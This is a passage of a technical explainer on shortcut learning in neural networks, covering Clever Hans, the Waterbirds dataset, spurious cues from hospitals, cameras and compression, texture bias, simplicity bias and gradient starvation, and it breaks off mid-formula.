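# Shortcut learning in deep networks, and the use of counterfactual data and staged curricula against it

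## What a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to solve its training task with a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, instead of the feature that makes the answer right. Engineers give the network inputs paired with the right answers, or labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Because the procedure measures only this match, the network can learn any rule that produces it. If nearly all the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, a network can label nearly all of them correctly by detecting grass. It will score well on similar photographs but fail on a cow on a beach. A shortcut is a decision rule of this kind, which works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental cue no longer accompanies the label.

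Psychologists encountered the same problem with animals. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was responding to a signal that von Osten did not know he was giving. Questioners who knew the answer tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when it came, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.

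"Clever Hans" is now a common name for a model that reaches right answers through an unintended cue, and the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* equates Clever Hans behaviour with the use of shortcuts. Pfungst had to separate the cue from the answer to expose the horse, because Hans would have kept answering the usual kind of question correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

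### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues treat every network as a decision rule, a mapping from each possible input to an output, and sort these rules into four nested sets. The outermost set holds all possible rules, most of them useless. One useless rule for telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons is to answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel. Every picture contains white pixels, so the rule calls everything a star.

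Some rules in this set get the training examples right. Some of these work only because of peculiarities in those examples and fail on new ones, which is overfitting. Others also pass an in-distribution test, which uses new data produced in the same way as the training data. Researchers usually create such a test by shuffling all their data and setting part of it aside. The intended solution passes this test and also works on out-of-distribution data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the in-distribution test but fail the out-of-distribution one.

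Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same placement. When they moved the shapes to other positions, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned a shortcut that used the position of the shapes and ignored what they looked like.

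At least three rules fit the original images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). An in-distribution test cannot separate them. Call the shape rule $f$ and the location rule $g$. As long as shape and location always go together, $f(x) = g(x)$ for every image $x$ that the data source can produce, so the two rules get the same images right, however large the test set is. If the source produces some exceptions, and the rules disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images, their accuracies can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. One exception in a hundred leaves a gap of at most one percentage point, which is easy to overlook.

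An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the shortcut's cue and the label. Randomizing size would make the pixel-counting rule fail but not the location rule, which has to be tested with random positions. Researchers therefore have to suspect a cue before they design the test, or change many things and see what happens.

Nothing in the training images favours location over shape, so the preference must come from the network and the way it learns. The architecture partly explains this preference. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

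### Waterbirds: features, groups and the worst group

Real photographs are more complex than images of stars and moons, and it is hard to know which cues they contain. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore built Waterbirds, a dataset in which they planted the cue themselves. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans, puffins and mallards) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

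The bird's own appearance is the core feature, meaning the property that the task is about and that still predicts the label when incidental cues change. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the data and the task, not on the model. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation.

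A group is the set of all examples with the same label and the same spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups of very unequal size. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

Standard training takes no notice of groups. It minimises the average loss over the training set,

$$\frac{\ell(\theta; x_1, y_1) + \ell(\theta; x_2, y_2) + \dots + \ell(\theta; x_n, y_n)}{n},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the output for input $x_i$ departs from the label $y_i$. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every image has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the total. A rule that read only the background would be right on 95% of images with this split, and wrong on every single member of two groups.

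Average accuracy hides such a failure for the same reason. The following numbers are invented, for a test set of 1,000 images in roughly the proportions of the training data:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 963 | 96.3% |

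The model's 96.3% accuracy looks excellent, but it gets most waterbirds on land wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. If each group counted equally, its average accuracy would be just under 80%.

The real figures show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a widely used image network, in the standard way, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image in all four groups correctly, so the training results did not reveal the problem. A rule based only on the background would score zero on the worst group, so the network must have used the birds to some extent. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut partially, and the sharp boundaries of the nested sets are an idealisation.

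Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in the test set equally between land and water, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure reliably. They computed the 97.3% by weighting the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set. A plain average over the test images would give the rare groups far more weight, so two papers' averages on Waterbirds are comparable only if both weight the groups in the same way.

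Researchers still use the dataset, with repairs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on a version with corrected labels and on another with a moderately different mix of species inside the minority group. Most existing methods had notably lower worst-group accuracy on the second version. A good worst-group score therefore applies only to the groups that researchers defined, as those groups appeared in the test.

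For a stricter account of core and spurious features, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into two parts and compares training with deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

In words, once the core feature is known, the spurious feature still adds information about the label $y$ during training but none in deployment. This definition works well when the core feature leaves the label partly uncertain. It fits the stars and moons example badly, because shape completely determines the label there. Location adds no information even in the training data, yet the network still used it. The looser definition, which only requires a spurious feature to predict the label by itself, covers both cases. The field still has no unified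 formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026).

### What "causal feature" means, and who decides

Many papers call the core feature the causal feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with an example in which $X_1$ influences $Y$ and $Y$ influences $X_2$, with random noise at each step. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone multiplies $X_1$ by 1, however much $X_1$ varies. The best multiplier for $X_2$ alone is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance both of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$. This multiplier is 0.952 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.976 when $\sigma^2$ is 20.

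That drift is small, but it shows that $X_2$ is unstable. If we intervene and hold $X_2$ at a fixed value, it no longer carries any information about $Y$, while $X_1$ predicts as well as before. In this literature, a causal feature usually means one that still predicts the label under such interventions. For Waterbirds, the intervention would be to paste the bird onto a different background.

In the chain, the reliable feature causes the label and the unreliable one is an effect of it. Images do not follow that pattern. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of someone writing the digit 7. The intention to write a 7 moves the hand, and the hand produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. On this account, the digit's shape is an effect of the label, just as $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, but a digit classifier should still use it.

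Arjovsky and colleagues address the objection in a dialogue between two fictional students. One replies that most image labels come from people who looked at the picture, so the pixels do cause the label. The other answers that this does not hold for every task, because the input may be an X-ray and the label a biopsy result. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists a third view, that hidden variables produce both the image and the label.

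The direction of cause matters for training. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, compare two text tasks. In one, a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and the text causes the votes. In the other, it predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the reviewer's opinion causes the text. Suppose the model should ignore sentiment in the first task and the film's genre in the second. If a hidden common cause links sentiment to votes, a model that ignores sentiment will make predictions that are statistically independent of it across all reviews. In the film task, predictions need to be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating. The two conditions generally conflict, and a training penalty that enforces the wrong one may fail to remove the dependence or may discard useful information.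 "Core feature" is the safer term because it doesn't imply a direction of cause.

All of these definitions depend on what people intend the model to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the task were to classify Waterbirds images by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations.

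Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers decide which correlations to call spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they read (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it does not generalise to new data (44%), that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

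One of these grounds can apply without the others. Bell and Wang give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon, so neither causes the other, but the brightness still predicts the tide fairly well. They also object that papers which appeal to generalisation rarely specify which new data they mean. If they meant data from every conceivable change, every feature would be spurious, because no correlation holds under all of them. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the innermost of the four nested sets, because "works out of distribution" has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the change.

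### Counterfactual examples, curricula and template answers

A counterfactual example is a copy of an example with only one property changed and a label that is correct for the changed version. If the change is to the core feature, the label changes too. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes the method as editing an example to flip its label, ideally without touching the spurious features, and *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) trained language models on sentences revised this way. The change can also be to the spurious feature, which leaves the label the same. For example, a gull is still labeled a waterbird when the background is changed to a forest.

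A curriculum is a planned order for training data or objectives. Standard training shuffles all the data together, whereas a curriculum might start with images whose background doesn't predict the kind of bird and add the others later. The hope is that what a network learns first will shape what it learns afterwards.

A template answer is an answer or explanation that fits the form of the task but hardly depends on the particular input. Template answers are mainly a problem in language models and multimodal models, which are language models that also take images or other media as input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that language models trained by trial and reward can produce reasoning that varies between attempts at the same problem but is much the same across different problems, so a reader could hardly tell which problem it was about.

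## How misleading cues get into training data

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately added the background cue to Waterbirds, but most misleading cues enter datasets by accident. They come from where objects are usually found, how people assemble the examples, the equipment and software that produce the files, and surface patterns of the objects themselves.

### Natural context

Cows mostly stand on grass, so a model can learn to identify cows by the grass even from a perfectly representative sample of cow photographs. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such backgrounds on CLIP, a family of models that learn by matching images from the web with their captions, using animal photographs from the nature site iNaturalist sorted by background. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of the polar bears on snow but only about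 71% of those on grass.

The same backgrounds had little influence on networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This doesn't show that ImageNet networks are more robust in general, because the team had chosen backgrounds that hurt a CLIP model. Each collection seems to bring its own cues. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from earlier work. Freight cars in ImageNet photographs often have graffiti on their sides, and pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, often carry watermarks that were added after the pictures were taken.

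### Selection: the pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Combining collections that are harmless separately can also create a cue. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from each of the other two sources.

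A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia case higher than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia, so guessing gives 0.5.

The hospital was a powerful cue. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. Networks could easily learn to tell the hospitals apart, and one that the team trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. The visible clues included the small metal markers that radiographers place beside the patient to show left and right.

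The network's lower score in Indiana does not by itself prove that it used this cue. Hospitals differ in many ways, and the Indiana set contained only about forty pneumonia cases, which makes its AUC imprecise. For better evidence, the team trained the model on subsets of the data in which pneumonia was either equally common at the two training hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. With the tenfold difference, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

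The researchers introduced this cue when they pooled the two hospitals' data. Within either archive, every image comes from the same hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict who is ill.

### Cameras and file processing

Cameras, and the software that saves and resizes their pictures, leave small regularities in the pixels. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, and a quality setting determines how much. People rarely notice the loss at ordinary settings. An earlier study found that vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, preserve these traces. *Invisible Shortcuts*, which shares several authors with that study, tests the explanation that encoders learn the traces because the traces help predict the labels or captions in the training data.

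This explanation holds only if traces and content are correlated in real collections. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned version of part of LAION, still include a record of the camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of these images into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Aperture differed between pictures of weddings and eyewear, and exposure time differed between pictures of birds and kitchens.

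The team then controlled the strength of the link between compression and class. They defined 22 JPEG settings, combining eleven quality levels with two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. At $p = 0\%$, the compression is unrelated to the class. At $p = 100\%$, it narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45, so a classifier that used only the compression would be right about 2% of the time.

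This weak hint was enough to change what the networks learned. As $p$ rose, a ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary test images held steady at first and then fell, while its accuracy on test images recompressed by the same scheme rose. At $p = 100\%$, the network's internal representation separated images from two example classes by JPEG setting and mixed the classes almost completely. Two vision transformers, which use a different architecture, also became more sensitive to compression traces as $p$ rose. When the team tied image resizing to the classes instead of compression, a ResNet50 became more sensitive to resizing traces.

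Stojnić and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify an image's processing and camera from the network's output. As the link between JPEG setting and class grew stronger, these classifiers became better at identifying the JPEG setting. They also became better at identifying resizing and the camera's make and aperture, which the team had not tied to the classes. The networks had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

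To measure how much such traces affect predictions, the team classified each test image by the labels of the training images most similar to it. In one run, the training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and those of all other classes had a different one. In the other run, they reversed this. A network that ignored compression would score the same both times. For a ResNet50 trained on unaltered ImageNet, the two scores differed by 2.7 percentage points. The difference was 4.2 points for resizing, and 3.5 points in a similar test that mixed photographs from smartphones and digital cameras. These effects are modest for a test in which the trace always favors either the correct class or the wrong ones, so compression probably changes few of this network's predictions in ordinary use.

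The effect varied widely between encoders. Models that learn from captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP, were among the most sensitive, as was a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained on class labels. DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions by matching altered views of the same image, was among the least sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the lack of labels that the traces could predict. Another possible explanation is that the altered views include colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. When the team trained a ResNet50 on ordinary ImageNet labels with extra alterations of this kind, the JPEG effect fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points and the resizing effect from 4.2 to 1.8, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The comparison between released models cannot separate the two explanations.

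The problem is worse when the label describes how a file was made. Datasets for detecting fake images, for example, often contain misleading compression and size cues.

### Voice recordings: perfect and inverted detectors

Speech researchers face a similar problem with detectors that distinguish real voices from synthetic or converted ones. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) used ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for this task. They altered every training recording of one class, real or fake, so that the trace left by the alteration perfectly predicted the label. In the test set, they altered either the same class or the opposite one.

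They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses as many fakes, proportionally, as it raises false alarms about real voices. A coin flip gives 50%. On the original data, an older statistical detector called a Gaussian mixture model had an equal error rate of 7.92%. The alterations changed it as follows:

| Alteration | Real altered in training and test | Fake altered in training and test | Real altered in training, fake in test | Fake altered in training, real in test |
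|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.99% | 97.85% |
| White noise | 0.00% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Loudness adjustment | 7.61% | 7.83% | 8.44% | 9.00% |
| Blanking of non-speech | 2.40% | 0.57% | 81.67% | 90.53% |
| µ-law encoding | 0.41% | 0.38% | 78.79% | 82.02% |

An error rate near 100% means that the detector labels nearly every fake as real and nearly every real voice as fake. This happened even though the cue was not uniform, with the MP3 bit rate varying at random between 16 and 256 kilobits per second and the noise ranging from very strong to faint.

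The paper also tested two neural networks, which showed the same broad pattern but were more sensitive to loudness. But it prints identical error rates for both networks in every row, which looks like a copying error, so the older model's figures are more reliable. The older model also learned the shortcut, which shows that this doesn't require a deep network.

Altering a whole class is much cruder than anything likely to happen by accident, but one of the five alterations was based on a real flaw in the data. Shim and colleagues included blanking the non-speech segments because earlier studies had reported that these segments differ systematically between real and fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019. A detector could therefore score well on the original benchmark partly by using those differences.

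### Texture and frequency patterns

Unlike these cues, texture belongs to the object. Nearly every photograph of an elephant shows elephant skin, whatever the camera or the background. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) pointed out that networks limited to small patches of an image could still do well on ImageNet, and concluded that texture alone could in principle be enough. If so, the data doesn't force a network to learn an object's overall shape.

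To see which cue networks used, the same researchers made images in which shape and texture conflicted. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin and an airplane's filled with clock faces. People named the shape almost every time, whereas four networks tended to name the texture. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) showed the network VGG-19 forty silhouettes, each filled with another object's surface. Its top answer matched the shape for only five of them. On average, it ranked the correct shape 209th among its 1,000 possible answers, which is poor but better than chance. Shape influenced its answers more for artefacts than for animals.

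Some surface patterns are easier to describe mathematically than to see. Any image can be broken down into waves of different fineness, called spatial frequencies, and a zebra's stripes stand out in this form. A frequency shortcut is a rule that relies on a small set of these frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn in Image Classification?*, trained networks on artificial data with cues in different frequency bands. The networks first learned whichever frequencies best separated the classes, whether coarse or fine. In natural images, some shortcuts corresponded to textures and others to shapes.

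A 2025 sequel, *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. These shortcuts hurt accuracy on drawings and other artistic renditions but could help on out-of-distribution tests that preserved texture.

Researchers still disagree about how far networks depend on texture. Images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but a network that follows texture may still be able to use shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Kayyam (2026) replies in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that sensitivity to short pieces of contour does not amount to understanding the whole outline. His accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in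 Deep Neural Networks*, compares both test methods on simple controlled images and finds that standard convolutional networks favour texture when it competes with global shape. These findings are compatible if networks use local contours but make little use of how they fit together.

A study from Biyu He's group at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, supports that reading with a much wider range of networks. Mugihiko Kato, He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of different designs and training methods. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. Some versions were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but removed the large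 outline. No network matched the human pattern across all conditions, and all did worse than people when only the overall silhouette could identify the object.

Networks still differ considerably in how they handle global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of images made from the same patches, so that only the arrangement distinguished one object from the other. A control network that could see only small regions scored at chance. DINOv2 and some recent caption-trained transformers, including the SigLIP family, were among the best performers. However, *Invisible Shortcuts* found SigLIP highly sensitive to camera and compression traces, so a network that uses global shape well can evidently still rely on other cues.

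### When more data helps

Collecting more data from the same source does not weaken a correlation. A Waterbirds training set a hundred times larger, built in the same way, would have 5,600 waterbirds on land instead of 56, but standard training would still give them the same share of the total weight. The larger number might help somewhat, because 5,600 varied exceptions are harder to memorise individually than 56.

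New sources can weaken the correlation. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction $a$ of the old data and $b$ of the new data, and the old data make up a fraction $w$ of the mixture, the overall agreement is

$$wa + (1-w)b.$$

Mixing equal amounts of data in which the cue agrees with the label 95% and 50% of the time lowers overall agreement to 72.5%. If the second source also has 95% agreement, the overall rate stays the same. The X-rays show that this calculation can miss a danger, because a new source may itself become a cue if its labels occur in different proportions from those in the original data.

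JPEG settings are more strongly associated with image classes in the full ImageNet collection than in the smaller standard set. The full collection, ImageNet-21k, has about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 classes, while the standard set has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found values of 0.047 in the smaller set and 0.067 in the larger. V tends to come out above zero even in unrelated data when there are many classes, and chance alone would give roughly 0.028 and 0.039 here. A standard correction for this leaves about 0.038 and 0.054. Networks of four designs were also more sensitive to JPEG compression traces after training on ImageNet-21k, though their training recipes differed slightly.

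Selecting different training images changed the results, even without adding more images. Three subsets of Re-LAION-2B, each with 6.4 million images, had weak, natural and strong links between camera settings and caption topics (V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, respectively). Networks trained on the strongly linked subset were the most easily distracted by camera differences, while those trained on the weakly linked subset recognised objects best.

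Generated images can also contain misleading cues. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The network was about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The generator had probably reproduced traces of this processing from its own training images, along with the correlations between those traces and image content.

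Scale seems to help more with the use of global shape. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks identified everyday objects from fragmented outlines. An earlier paper on this work, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reported that most networks barely beat chance, and that only those trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance. Kayyam argues that more data will not cure texture bias, but limits the claim to purely feed-forward convolutional networks. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* found that larger models and higher-quality training data both made CLIP rely less on usual backgrounds.

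## Why training picks the shortcut first

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, first learns whatever lowers the loss quickly, even if something else would serve better in the end. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, or weights, would change the average loss. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, and the bird itself agrees in practically all of them. A procedure that searched for the most reliable feature would settle on the bird, but gradient descent can learn the background first if that lowers the loss faster.

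A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $c$ equals $y$ in every example, and the cue $s$ equals $y$ in 95% of them. The model receives the cue at full strength and the core feature at a tenth of its strength:

$$f = w_s\, s + w_c\,(0.1\,c).$$

A positive output means $+1$. The loss is the usual logistic one, $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$. The quantity $yf$, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. Each example pulls on the weights with a force proportional to

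$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,yf}}.$$

Both weights start at zero, so every example pulls with force 0.5. On the cue's weight, 95% of the examples pull up and 5% pull down, so the cue's contribution to the output grows at a rate of $0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. All the examples pull the core weight the same way, but its contribution grows at only $0.1^2 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. The cue's contribution therefore grows 90 times as fast, even though the cue is less reliable. The 0.1 is squared because the weak core signal moves its weight less, and each movement of the weight then changes the output less.

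As the cue's weight grows, the pull from the 95% fades because the model becomes confidently right about them, while the pull from the exceptions rises because it becomes confidently wrong about those. While the core feature's contribution is still negligible, the two sides balance when the cue's weight reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. An ordinary example then pulls with force 0.05 and an exception with force 0.95, so the average pull towards the core feature has dropped from 0.5 to $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. The core feature, which was already slow, now grows at about a fifth of its original pace, and half of the remaining pull comes from one example in twenty. Without exceptions, the cue's weight would keep growing and the pull towards the core feature would fade towards zero.

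In this linear model, the exceptions keep shifting the weights until the core feature outweighs the cue, but this can take a very long time. Networks with hidden layers, which combine their inputs in non-linear ways, have additional biases.

### Predictive features and available features

The example separates two properties of a feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls them predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

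To vary predictivity and availability separately, the researchers generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. A feature's predictivity was the probability that the sign of its number matched the label. They changed availability in two ways before mixing both features into an input of 100 numbers. Amplification multiplied one feature by a larger factor than the other. Nesting passed one feature through layers of a random network, so recovering it took more computation.

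Both features carried some information, so even the best possible classifier would have used the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured a network's bias as how much more it relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did. The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally reliable, networks favoured whichever feature was more amplified, and with enough amplification they favoured a less reliable shortcut. For a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias increased with network depth. It was also larger in networks with non-linear units than in otherwise identical linear ones.

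Their theory for very wide networks with one hidden layer predicts that a network of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and block negative ones) relies more on the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. Here $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the distance of each class's average from zero. A feature that is 90% reliable has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is 85% reliable has $\mu = 1.04$. By this formula, the network relies more on the less reliable feature if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

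The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The derivation uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU network's behaviour and assumes little noise, and the difference between the two features first appears in a ninth derivative. For linear networks, the theory predicts no bias. This is compatible with the opening example because the theory describes the function the network has learned by the end of training, while the example describes how the network gets there.

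Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle more available by making it larger. A ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so size alone might explain part of their influence.

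They then trained networks on Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. The networks were far more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would have been. It would be circular to call the background "more available" only because networks used it. But the team also tested availability directly by enlarging the birds, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour. These changes raised accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong label.

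### Simplicity bias

A feature is also easier to use when its relation to the label is simple. Gradient descent tends to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers had mostly used this bias to explain why networks with millions of weights do not overfit more, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also be harmful.

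"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy that feature allows. If all positive examples lie on one side of a threshold, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four. One of the paper's datasets had fifty features, one that needed a single piece and 49 with five bands, and any one of them alone was enough for perfect accuracy.

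Shuffling a feature's values among the examples destroys its connection with the label, so the resulting change in accuracy shows whether a trained network used that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Shuffling the 49 others together made no difference, so the networks had learned nothing usable from any of them.

Networks still relied on the simple feature when Shah and colleagues made it less predictive. In that version, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features still allowed 100%. This goes beyond the usual shortcut problem because the preference also lowered accuracy on in-distribution data.

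In a version with pictures, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The networks classified the images by the digit alone. Averaging several networks did not remove this bias, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a related result in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the direction that separates them, however many more complex features are present. They also found that networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, depended on only a few directions in the input. This second finding is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because in Waterbirds those few directions could describe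 the bird rather than the background.

A feature's availability depends on more than its simplicity. In Hermann and colleagues' amplification experiments, both features had an equally simple relation to the label, yet networks favoured the amplified one. A background may be easy to use because "blue or green" is a simple distinction, because it fills most of the picture, or for both reasons.

### Gradient starvation

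The fading pull in the opening example is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended it to features that differ in strength for any reason.

Their simplest demonstration used two classes of points on a plane, interlocked so that a good boundary had to curve. A network with 500 hidden units learned the curved boundary and used both coordinates. Then they shifted the points slightly, until a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now learned a straight boundary that ran close to the points and used only the horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate carried as much information as before, but once the network had found the line, almost no loss remained to drive further learning.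 Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

In their formal definition, $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

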